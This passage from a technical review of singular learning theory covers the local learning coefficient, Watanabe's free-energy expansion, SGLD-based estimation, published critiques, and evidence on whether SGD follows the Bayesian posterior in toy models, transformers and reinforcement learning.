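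Less is known about which valley such a run ends in. When the learning rate shrinks to zero, the final valley depends on the starting point and on chance events early in training. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* reports no known result that gives the probability of ending in each valley.

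## The local learning coefficient as a measure of complexity

The posterior divides its mass among valleys according to their regional free energies. For a valley shaped like a quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions, with Hessian $H$ at the minimum $\theta^*$, the integral has a simple form:

$$F_W \approx N L(\theta^*) + \frac{d}{2}\log N + \frac{1}{2}\log\det H + \text{constant}.$$

As data accumulate, the region of well-fitting parameters shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ in every direction, so each parameter adds $\frac{1}{2}\log N$. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing statistical models, is the first two terms up to a factor of two. It measures complexity by the number of parameters, which is wrong for neural networks.

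### Singular models

A statistical model is regular if no two parameter settings give the same probability distribution and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes with the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular.

Neural networks are singular. If all the outgoing weights of a hidden neuron are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, raising the outgoing weights of one and lowering those of the other by the same amount also leaves the output unchanged. The curvature along such directions is zero, so $\det H = 0$ and the third term of the formula is minus infinity.

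Smith and Le's version of the formula avoids the infinity by including the curvature of the prior, so a direction without curvature in the loss adds no penalty. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) object in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that this works only for a very benign kind of degeneracy. The formula is correct if the loss is exactly constant in that direction. But a loss that rises as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum also has zero curvature there, and such a direction adds $\frac{1}{4}\log N$ to the penalty.

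### Measuring complexity by volume

Singular learning theory (SLT), which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the parameter count with a measure of volume. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the population loss, the average loss on fresh data instead of the training set. Around a local minimum $\theta^*$ of $\mathcal{L}$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose population loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

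$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the positive integer $m$ is its multiplicity. Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes the whole parameter space and equals the smallest LLC among the global minima. Lau and colleagues introduced the local version.

When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify parameters whose loss is twice as close to the minimum. It equals $d/2$ in a regular model and is smaller at a degenerate solution.

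A smooth, invertible change of parameters can change the constant $c$ but not $\lambda$. Such a change can also alter measures of flatness based on curvature. For example, rescaling two successive layers can change the curvature without changing the network's output.

If the loss is $w^2$, the parameters with loss below $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the exponent $\lambda$ is $1/2$. Changing the loss to $100w^2$ makes the interval ten times shorter but leaves the exponent the same.

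If the loss is $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. The same number appears in the free energy. Substituting $u = N^{1/4}w$ gives

$$\int e^{-Nw^4}\,dw = N^{-1/4}\int e^{-u^4}\,du \approx 1.81\,N^{-1/4},$$

and minus the logarithm of this is $\frac{1}{4}\log N - 0.59$.

The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. Inside the square where both parameters lie between $-1$ and $1$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ on an area of

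$$4\sqrt{\epsilon} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(-\log\epsilon).$$

The second term dominates for small $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. At any other point on the axes, the loss is quadratic in one direction and constant in the other, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. The crossing point's only advantage is its higher multiplicity, and this advantage is weak. With a flat prior on the square, the central box of half-width 0.1, which contains a tenth of the length of the axes, holds 42 percent of the posterior mass at a million examples and 69 percent at a trillion.

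For harder cases, Watanabe uses a theorem from algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities. It guarantees coordinates in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, while the volume element gains a factor $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$. The LLC is then the smallest value of

$$\frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j}$$

over all coordinates and all the coordinate patches that cover the point. The multiplicity is the number of coordinates in a patch that attain this value. The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ already has the required form, with $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ and $h_1 = h_2 = 0$. Both ratios are $1/2$, which again gives a multiplicity of 2.

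The two-parameter network $uwx$, whose stationary distribution Ziyin and colleagues derived, shows how the LLC corrects the parameter count. If the best product $uw$ is 1, the population loss is a constant plus a multiple of $(uw-1)^2$. The loss is constant along the curve of best solutions and quadratic across it, so the LLC is $1/2$, whereas half the parameter count is 1.

### Watanabe's expansion

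With these quantities, Watanabe's expansion of the regional free energy is

$$F_W = N L(\theta^*) + \lambda\log N - (m-1)\log\log N + O(1),$$

where $L(\theta^*)$ is the training loss at the minimum of the population loss and the last term stays bounded in probability as $N$ grows. For a regular model it reduces to the BIC formula.

The proof assumes independent examples and a fixed number of parameters. It also assumes a bounded region in which no other equally good minimum is more degenerate than $\theta^*$, and a prior that is positive there. The log-likelihood must be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. This excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero.

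A further condition, relatively finite variance, has two parts. All optimal parameters in the region must give the same distribution, and the log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and any other must have a mean that is at least a fixed multiple of its mean square. Both parts hold automatically if the network can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data, but note that these assumptions are sufficient and not always necessary.

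Watanabe also derived the generalization error of Bayesian prediction. According to a forum comment by Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian prediction is about $\lambda/N$, where $\lambda$ is the global learning coefficient and $N$ is the number of examples. The proof in Watanabe's book uses somewhat stricter assumptions than later versions of the theory. For a network with a million parameters, a learning coefficient of 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the predicted error is 0.01 per example, whereas substituting $d/2$ for $\lambda$ would give 5. The result applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, so it does not directly apply to a single network trained with SGD.

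### A switch between two solutions

The loss term grows like $N$ and the complexity term only like $\log N$, so the solution with the highest posterior probability can change as data accumulate. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) write the log posterior odds between two solutions as the difference in loss times $N$ plus the difference in LLC times $\log N$, up to smaller terms.

Suppose that an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but an LLC higher by 5. The accurate solution gains $0.01N$ from its fit and loses $5\log N$ to its complexity:

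| Examples | Gain from fit | Cost of complexity | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about even |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the accurate solution |

If the two losses were equal, the odds in favor of the simple solution would grow like $N^5$. The advantage from a lower LLC grows with the amount of data, whereas the wide basin's volume in the earlier example of two flat-bottomed basins gave it a fixed advantage of $\log 100$.

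The table omits the bounded terms, which can move the crossover. If these terms favour the simple solution by 10, the crossover rises to about 5,290 examples. They can be far larger in a large network. With the volume advantage of about 10,000 from the earlier million-parameter example, the accurate solution overtakes the simple one only after about a million examples.

### Estimating the LLC with an auxiliary sampler

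Researchers know the exact LLC for only a few kinds of model, so they usually estimate it by sampling. The estimator of Lau and colleagues follows from the way the free energy depends on temperature. Consider a tempered posterior near $\theta^*$, proportional to $e^{-N\beta L(\theta)}$. Its normalizing integral, relative to the loss at $\theta^*$, is roughly proportional to $(N\beta)^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $N\beta$ gives an average excess loss of $\lambda/(N\beta)$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the estimator

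$$\hat\lambda = N\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] - L(\theta^*)\big),\qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log N}.$$

In physical terms, $\lambda$ is a heat capacity because it measures the rise in average loss per unit of temperature. The choice of $\beta$ makes $N$ times the average excess loss equal to $\lambda\log N$, which is the complexity term in the free energy. With 100,000 examples, an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of 8.7 for $\lambda$.

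To obtain the average, Lau and colleagues run SGLD from the trained parameters $\theta^*$ and add a Gaussian pull of strength $\gamma$ that keeps the sampler nearby. The sampler's target is thus proportional to

$$\exp\left(-N\beta L(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right).$$

The Gaussian pull reduces the contribution of flatter directions to $\hat\lambda$. A quadratic direction with curvature $a$ contributes $\frac{1}{2}N\beta a/(N\beta a+\gamma)$ instead of the theoretical $\frac{1}{2}$. With 100,000 examples and $\gamma = 1$, this is 0.49 for a curvature of 0.01, 0.23 for 0.0001 and 0.004 for 0.000001. A sufficiently flat direction therefore contributes almost nothing, as if it were exactly flat. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull preserves the LLC in the large-data limit under suitable conditions on $\gamma$.

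The estimate also requires careful tuning. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler does not reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 percent of each run. A negative estimate means the sampler found parameters with a lower loss than $\theta^*$, which can happen when training has not reached a minimum.

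Lau and colleagues checked the accuracy of their estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact learning coefficients of these networks, and the estimates agreed well with those values for networks of about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The true values for ordinary networks are unknown, so Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons between estimates made under the same settings.

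This sampler is a measuring tool, separate from the SGD run that produced $\theta^*$. It starts after that run and has its own injected noise, temperature and pull. In one test on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues generated the parameters directly, without a training run. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call the sampler's target the "local Bayesian model" of a trained parameter. A low estimate shows that this local posterior is broad in the relevant sense, but not how SGD reached the point or whether SGD favours such points. Wang and Murfet describe the claim that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

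*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a method that takes less compute. It estimates the local volume itself from a small number of samples, without waiting for SGLD to equilibrate. It can also define the neighbourhood by how much the network's outputs change, measured by KL divergence, so it works far from a minimum.

### A benchmark for local samplers

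The deep linear networks also reveal a gap in the theory of SGLD, because the existing proofs that it converges exclude their losses. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) proves that the loss of such a network is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers. With two or more layers, the gradient therefore grows faster than linearly far from the minima, and a sampler with a fixed step size can overshoot by increasing amounts. Earlier theorems show that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges on such losses.

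Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether samplers recover the correct local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the smallest LLC among all optimal parameters, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at any particular one. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark computes the exact LLC at each test point. It uses the most degenerate optimal points in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and less degenerate, generic points in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

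Each of the five samplers compared gave estimates that were correct on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did this, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. SGLD with RMSProp, which takes smaller steps for parameters with larger recent gradients, performed best. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks in the correct order of LLC. It also failed conspicuously when its steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

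The errors also depended on the kind of point. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic points but consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones, while the RMSProp version systematically overestimated it at generic points. An error that varies with degeneracy can distort comparisons between solutions.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer language model. RMSProp again gave more consistent results, but the true values are unknown, so this test measures stability and not accuracy. There is still no theoretical explanation for why local sampling works on such losses.

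### Objections to the large-data limit

The expansion describes the limit where $N$ goes to infinity and the network stays fixed. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that the limit is mathematically correct but doubts that real networks come near it. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

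Real singularities may also be only approximate. Almost any small change to a loss function removes its degeneracy, except for the part due to exact symmetries of the architecture, and Vaintrob considers that part too small to explain the measured effects. For example, the loss $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ has an exact LLC of $1/2$, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. At the estimator's usual temperature and without a pull, the expected estimate is 0.27 with 117,000 examples and reaches 0.49 only with about two billion. For ordinary amounts of data, the LLC of the simpler loss $w^4$, which is $1/4$, is the better description, but Watanabe's theorem gives no criterion for when such a substitution is safe.

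Vaintrob gives two cases in which approximating the loss by a singular loss function fails. The first is a network that learns addition modulo a fixed number. A mean-field analysis, which treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution, predicts the network's Bayesian behaviour, and experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term of the free energy comes from the spread of weights across many neurons rather than from the neighbourhood of a singular point. Unlike an LLC, the coefficient of this term can be irrational.

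The second case approximates a weight matrix by a product of two thinner matrices. SLT gives a special prediction if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and there are enough data to resolve the smallest nonzero one. In trained networks the singular values fall off gradually, with no gap between large and negligible ones. Vaintrob argues that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth of the free energy with $N$, though this calculation is only a sketch.

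Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the LLC paper, had already answered a similar objection in the discussion of Skalse (2023), *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He regards the validity of the limit as an empirical question and says that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at small $N$ in a toy model. Whether it works as well for large language models was still open.

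Vaintrob accepts the measurements of $\hat\lambda$. The quantity is a heat capacity whether or not a singularity produces it, and Vaintrob recommends describing such results in thermodynamic terms. On this view, a measured difference in $\hat\lambda$ between two networks is still informative at the temperature of the measurement. Using $\hat\lambda$ in the expansion to predict the posterior at a different $N$ also requires assuming that $\hat\lambda$ changes little with scale, which Vaintrob believes is false in the cases of interest.

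### Complexity relative to a model

Skalse's own objection concerns generalization. A low LLC means that a solution is simple for a particular model to represent, which need not match any independent notion of simplicity. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-parameter model:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x),\qquad 0\le w\le 1,$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the data come from the table, the squared error near $w = 0$ grows like $w^{16}$ and the LLC is $1/16$. If they come from the identity, the error is quadratic around $w = 1$ and the LLC is $1/2$. By the $\lambda/N$ rule, Bayesian prediction then has eight times less error on the random table than on the identity.

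Skalse concludes that SLT cannot explain why neural networks generalize unless it adds assumptions about how parameters map to functions. The infinite-data limit does not help, because classical learning theory already guarantees that a broad class of learners generalizes well with unlimited data. Forré replies that the learning coefficient depends on the map from parameters to functions, the prior, and the true distribution. He adds that it gives an average rate of error rather than a worst-case bound.

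Murfet argued that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize, subject to doubts about the large-data limit and the gap between Bayesian inference and SGD. He said it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Both therefore accept that Watanabe's theorem does not imply that solutions with low LLC are the ones humans would call simple, although Skalse expects low LLC and simplicity to be correlated in neural networks.

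One participant sketched a reason for such a correlation. When a network with four hidden neurons is trained on data generated by a network with three, it has a spare neuron, and the freedom to vary that neuron's weights lowers the LLC of the best solutions. It has no such freedom when the data come from a four-neuron network. The argument supports a preference for functions that small networks can compute, but it explains good generalization only if real data resemble the output of small networks.

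### What SLT adds to counting parameters

Erdil (2023), in *My Impression of Singular Learning Theory*, doubts that the algebraic geometry is necessary. Since computers store parameters with finite precision, one can count the settings that implement each function. A function with many settings then receives more probability, and if functions that take few bits to specify have many settings, the result resembles a preference for simplicity. Erdil also objects that analytic functions are unusually rigid, since their values in a small region determine them everywhere. A commenter added that the idea of a bias toward simple functions goes back to the 1990s. (Erdil further assumes that SGD samples a Gibbs distribution, which in general requires uniform noise.)

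Another commenter replied with the example of the loss $\theta_1^2\theta_2^2$, where the network's output is $\theta_1\theta_2x$. Every point on the two axes gives the zero function, so counting the settings per function cannot distinguish these points, but SLT distinguishes the origin from the rest. Erdil answered that the origin also stands out in a discrete count if one includes nearby settings whose outputs are almost zero, and asked why it matters which of several equivalent settings a network has.

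Which solution training approaches can matter when it stops nearby instead of exactly on the solution. Moving both parameters by 0.1 from the origin gives an output of $0.01x$, while the same move from $(0, 1)$ gives $0.11x$. Erdil concedes that SLT better describes how the weight of such points changes as the data grow and the tolerance shrinks, but doubts that this yields new predictions about neural networks.

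## Whether SGD prefers degenerate solutions as the posterior does

Watanabe's expansion describes how the posterior's mass moves between solutions as the number of examples grows, whereas SGD updates one parameter vector over time, usually on a fixed dataset. The theorem does not imply that SGD favours solutions with a low LLC. Researchers have looked for a connection between SGD and the posterior in loss landscapes small enough to analyse, and by estimating the LLC while networks train.

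### Flat directions without noise

A linear model whose slope is a polynomial in the parameters, $f(x) = Q(w)\,x$, can have minima of any chosen degeneracy. Suppose the inputs and targets are independent standard normals, so the best slope is zero. The population loss is then $\frac{1}{2}Q(w)^2$ plus a constant. The gradient for each example is a multiple of $\nabla Q(w)$, so minibatch noise acts only along $\nabla Q$ and disappears wherever $\nabla Q$ is zero.

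For both $Q = (w_1^2+w_2^2)\,w_1$ and $Q = (w_1^2+w_2^2)\,w_1^2$, the excess loss is zero on the whole line $w_1 = 0$, and the origin is the most degenerate point on that line.

| | $\frac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$ | $\frac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| LLC on the line, away from the origin | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| LLC at the origin | 1/3 | 1/4, with multiplicity 2 |
| Posterior mass within 0.3 of the origin | 85% | 52% |
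| SGD started on the line | drifts toward the origin | does not move |

The posterior masses are for a million examples and a flat prior on the disc of radius 1. If the mass were spread evenly along the line, 30 percent of it would lie within 0.3 of the origin.

In the first landscape, $\nabla Q$ on the line points straight across it, so the noise keeps pushing runs off the line, where the loss slopes toward the origin. Simulated runs zigzag toward the origin and slow down as they approach it. Averaging over the sideways fluctuations gives a drift of about $-\eta^2 w_2^3/B$ per step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, a run takes about ten million steps to go from a distance of 1 to 0.1 from the origin, or about 100,000 with the usual momentum.

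In the second landscape, $\nabla Q$ is zero everywhere on the line, so neither slope nor noise moves a run that reaches it. A run that starts at $(0.3, 1)$ approaches about $(0, 0.96)$ and goes no further. In a simulation with the same settings, 1,000 runs were still spread over the whole line after 5,000 steps.

The posterior only mildly favors the origin in the second landscape, because the origin's sole advantage is its multiplicity. SGD and the posterior differ more sharply in one dimension. The loss $(w-w_0)^6(w+w_0)^4$ has minima at $w_0$, with an LLC of 1/6, and at $-w_0$, with an LLC of 1/4. As data accumulate, the posterior's mass moves to $w_0$, but SGD runs that started in the valley around $-w_0$ never left it during the simulation. More runs ended at $w_0$, the more degenerate minimum, but only because its valley is wider and so contained more of the random starting points. That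 share depends on where the runs start, and adding data does not increase it.

SGD can also agree with the posterior for a different reason. The loss $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$, again up to a factor of one half, has a quadratic minimum and a quartic one. With $w_0 = 1.8$, almost all of 10,000 simulated runs ended at the quartic minimum within 500 steps, which is the minimum the posterior favors. The curvature at the quadratic minimum is about 168, close to the threshold of 200 above which SGD becomes unstable with a learning rate of 0.01. The learning rate and the curvature at the quadratic minimum strongly affected how fast runs escaped from it, while the batch size had little effect. If the temperature $\eta/B$ had driven the escapes, the batch size should have mattered as much as the learning rate.

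### Uniform noise and the pull toward degenerate points

Runs stick in the second landscape because of the shape of the noise. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, analyses landscapes of this kind with uniform noise. The process is

$$dX = -\beta\,\nabla V(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW,$$

where $V$ is a non-negative loss and $\beta$ is large. It describes SGLD, or SGD with uniform noise and learning rate $\eta = 1/\beta$, and one unit of time stands for $1/\eta^2$ steps. If a stationary distribution exists, it is the Gibbs distribution $e^{-\beta V}$. Larsson's question is how a run moves among parameters that all have zero loss, where it has no ridge to cross.

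The main example is $V = x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2}$, which is zero on both axes. Suppose that a run starts on the $x_1$-axis, away from the origin. The coordinate $x_2$ fluctuates in a narrow band around zero and settles quickly, while $x_1$ changes slowly. For any fixed $x_1$, the equilibrium average of $\beta V$ is $1/(2k_2)$. Since the derivative of $V$ with respect to $x_1$ is $2k_1V/x_1$, the slow coordinate follows

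$$dx_1 \approx -\frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\frac{1}{x_1}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW.$$

The valley around the axis widens toward the origin, and fluctuations across the valley push the SGD run in that direction. The push grows without limit as the run nears the origin, so the run reaches the origin whenever $k_1 \ge k_2$, and for smaller $k_1$ as well.

If $k_1 > k_2$, the $x_2$-axis has the lower LLC, $1/(2k_1)$ compared with $1/(2k_2)$ for the $x_1$-axis. The run then switches to the $x_2$-axis and stays on it, passing through the origin repeatedly. If $k_1 = k_2$, the two axes have the same LLC, and the run stops at the origin, where the multiplicity is higher.

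The same averaging gives a drift of $-2/w_2$ in the first of the sticky landscapes and $-1/w_2$ in the second, so runs with uniform noise reach the origin in both. They also approach it much faster than runs with SGD's own noise. At the point $(0, 1)$ of the first landscape, SGD's noise with batches of 20 has a variance of 1/20 across the line and none along it. If the noise had a variance of 1/20 in every direction, a run would reach the origin after 200,000 steps on average. With SGD's own noise, a run is still 0.58 from the origin after the same number of steps.

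Larsson's theorem covers any loss that is an analytic function of the parameters. It divides the zero-loss parameters into strata, each with a single LLC and multiplicity. For each stratum, Larsson derives a candidate for the random motion along it in the limit of large $\beta$. Within the region under study, this motion can leave its stratum only for a more degenerate one. This suggests that a run moves through increasingly degenerate strata until it arrives at the most degenerate one it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set. If a more degenerate solution lies in a disconnected part of that set, the posterior still concentrates there, but a run can get there only by crossing the region of higher loss in between.

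Larsson proves that an integral that characterizes a random process converges on each stratum, but does not prove that the noisy gradient process itself converges. The theorem does not join the motions on different strata into one process. It also requires uniform noise. Larsson says that noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, as in the sticky landscapes, is of particular interest but that the method does not cover it. Like Watanabe's expansion, the theorem excludes ReLU networks. $V$ is the loss on a fixed training set, whereas the LLC in Watanabe's expansion is defined for the population loss. Larsson calls connecting the two rigorously an interesting open problem.

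### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a stationary distribution for SGD that depends directly on the LLC. They start from the observation that weights late in training often drift more slowly than a random walk, whose distance from its starting point grows like $t^{1/2}$. They fit a smaller exponent and compare SGD to a particle diffusing through a porous material, where dead ends and bottlenecks slow it down.

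In this analogy the low-loss parameters are the pores, and the LLC, written $\lambda$, measures how their volume scales. A second number, the spectral dimension $d_s$, measures how fast the particle fills the volume that it can reach. A relation from the physics of porous media then gives a displacement that grows like $t^{d_s/(2\lambda)}$. For motion at a chosen length scale $\xi$, it gives an effective diffusion coefficient of

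$$D_\xi = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}.$$

In a region where $\lambda$ is roughly constant, the stationary distribution is proportional to $e^{-\gamma L/D_\xi}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the drift toward lower loss. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior, and its temperature depends on the region's LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the tempering to mean that SGD gives too much weight to some regions because it cannot easily reach the others.

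The derivation replaces SGD's uneven noise with a single number, and the argument for this step is weak. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, and show that the covariance comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity matrix when the learning rate is small or the batch is large. But the noise shrinks to zero in that limit, so the covariance can approach a multiple of the identity while the noise remains just as uneven relative to its size. Their assumption also implies that there is no noise in exactly flat directions, which stops SGD in the second sticky landscape.

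They test the slow drift on language and image models, and the fitted power laws explain nearly all the variation in displacement. This supports the power law more than the role of the LLC, because they obtain $d_s$ by multiplying the fitted exponent by $2\lambda$, so any value of $\lambda$ would fit equally well. For ResNet-18, the exponent is 0.004, so the displacement grows by only 3 percent over 2,000 steps.

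In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with the posterior. They trained 500 networks from different random starts on 512 points from "moons", a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. They discarded the runs that had not converged, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of samples from SGLD. Before tempering, SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After tempering with $\xi = 0.5$, the KL divergence between the two sets of shares was only 0.009.

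This close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ by checking which values brought the theoretical distribution close to the observed one, so the scale is a fitted parameter. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest LLC. Samplers move slowly between separate clusters, so these starting points may have influenced the SGLD shares. The comparison also covers only how many solutions fall into each cluster, not how they are distributed within one.

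The theory also assumes that a stationary distribution exists and that training approaches it, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker list as a limitation. The moons experiment ran for 800 steps (200 epochs with batches of 128). At the learning rate of 0.01, that was too few for directions with curvature well below 0.1 to settle.

### Sample size and training time

Experiments on networks have concentrated on sudden changes. A Bayesian transition is the posterior's switch between solutions, described earlier, and depends on the number of examples. A dynamical transition is a sudden drop in the loss during a training run, often after a long plateau, and depends on the number of steps. If training uses each example only once, the two can be compared by the number of examples seen so far, but if it passes repeatedly over the same data, the posterior stays the same throughout the run.

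*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* studies both kinds of transition in one small network, an autoencoder that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. In the main example the network has six inputs and two hidden units, and only one input is active at a time. The network assigns each input an arrow in the plane. At certain critical points of the loss, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. These solutions are simple enough that the researchers could derive their LLCs exactly:

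| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias on the ignored output | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fixes two weights and a bias that the pentagon leaves free, and each fixed parameter adds 1/2 to the LLC. The negative log-likelihood in this model is half the squared error, so the hexagon's log-likelihood is higher than the pentagon's by about 0.0103 per example, while its complexity penalty is larger by $1.5\log N$. Counting only these two terms, the hexagon becomes more probable than the pentagon under the posterior at about 1,000 examples. Posterior samples confirmed the main transition the theory predicts.

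SGD moves between the same polygons. The loss plateaus and then drops, and the estimated LLC jumps up with each drop. The researchers call this pattern "opposing staircases". They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition.

Murfet explains why a rise in the LLC is evidence of a Bayesian transition. Given enough data, the posterior always favours the solution with the lower loss, so the main condition for a transition to that solution is that it has a higher LLC. Researchers can check this by estimating the LLC before and after the loss drops, even in networks too large for an exact calculation.

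This criterion is easy to satisfy because it compares only two solutions at a time. The pentagon with a positive bias overtakes the plain pentagon in posterior mass at about 3,500 examples, so a move from the plain pentagon to it would then satisfy the criterion. But by then the hexagon has about 20 billion times the posterior mass of either pentagon. Going by the leading terms, the posterior does not concentrate on the pentagon with a positive bias at any sample size. A run could therefore satisfy the criterion at every move while visiting solutions on which the posterior never concentrates.

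Opposing staircases can also arise without any sampling. In deep linear networks, plain gradient descent passes near a series of saddle points. It learns the strongest components of the data first, and the rank of the solution increases as the loss falls. The toy-model paper reviews these results and suggests that singular learning theory may provide their theoretical basis. But these results also offer a simpler explanation of the staircases, which is that gradient descent learns the steep parts of the task first because their gradients are larger. The toy model shows that the same solutions organize both SGD and the posterior. This is a substantial result, but it does not establish that SGD spends time in those solutions, or leaves them, as the posterior would.

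### Staircases in transformers and reinforcement learning

Two later studies, by Hoogland and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues (both 2025), found dynamical transitions with a rising LLC in transformers trained on text and on a synthetic task, fitting a linear regression from examples in the prompt. The LLC estimates mark changes in what the network has learned, but because they are local, they don't measure how much posterior mass lies elsewhere.

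Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. There is no likelihood in this setting, so they define a generalized posterior,

$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto \phi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a prior, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, and $G_n$ is an estimate of the regret, the amount by which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The episodes may come from earlier versions of the agent, and the estimate reweights them to correct for this. Elliott and colleagues prove that Watanabe's expansion holds to leading order around a local minimum of the regret, with regret in place of loss. The main assumption is that no episode's reward can exceed the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds if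 the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal strategy.

From this they predict that an agent should progress from simple strategies with high regret to complex strategies with low regret. They tested the prediction with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. The agent first learns to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is. It then learns to head for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way when it can. Finally, it learns to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average LLC estimates for these three strategies were 28, 126 and 329, and the estimate rose rapidly at each change of strategy.

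These results confirm the predicted order, but they don't show whether the share of agents using each strategy matches the share that the generalized posterior assigns to it. Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between this posterior and the distribution of SGD's endpoints is still an open question. To relate training time to the posterior's sample size $n$, they propose letting $n$ be the number of episodes the agent has seen. This is an analogy, because SGD uses each batch for one update from its current parameters, whereas the posterior weighs all the episodes at once.

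The same experiment could support a stricter test. With some settings, the agents skip the middle strategy and go directly from the first to the last, as the posterior can too. If the last strategy has no regret and the LLCs are 28, 126 and 329, the leading terms favour the middle strategy at some sample size only if it removes at least a third of the first strategy's regret. Otherwise the last strategy overtakes the first before the middle one does. If the agents skipped the middle strategy exactly when it removed less than a third, this would be much stronger evidence that SGD follows the posterior than a rising LLC is. However, the LLCs can change with the settings, so the test would need new estimates for each setting.

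After an agent has found the best strategy, its LLC estimate slowly falls while its behaviour hardly changes. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD moving to simpler representations of the same strategy. This decline bears more directly on whether SGD prefers degenerate solutions than the staircases do. In the staircases, the LLC rises as regret falls, so lower regret alone could explain the move, but during the decline there is little regret left to remove.

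### Grokking and a falling LLC

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to generalize to new ones. Both the memorizing and the generalizing solution fit the training data almost perfectly, so the posterior's choice between them depends mainly on the complexity term. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* examines this case in networks that learn addition modulo a prime $p$ and have one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs.

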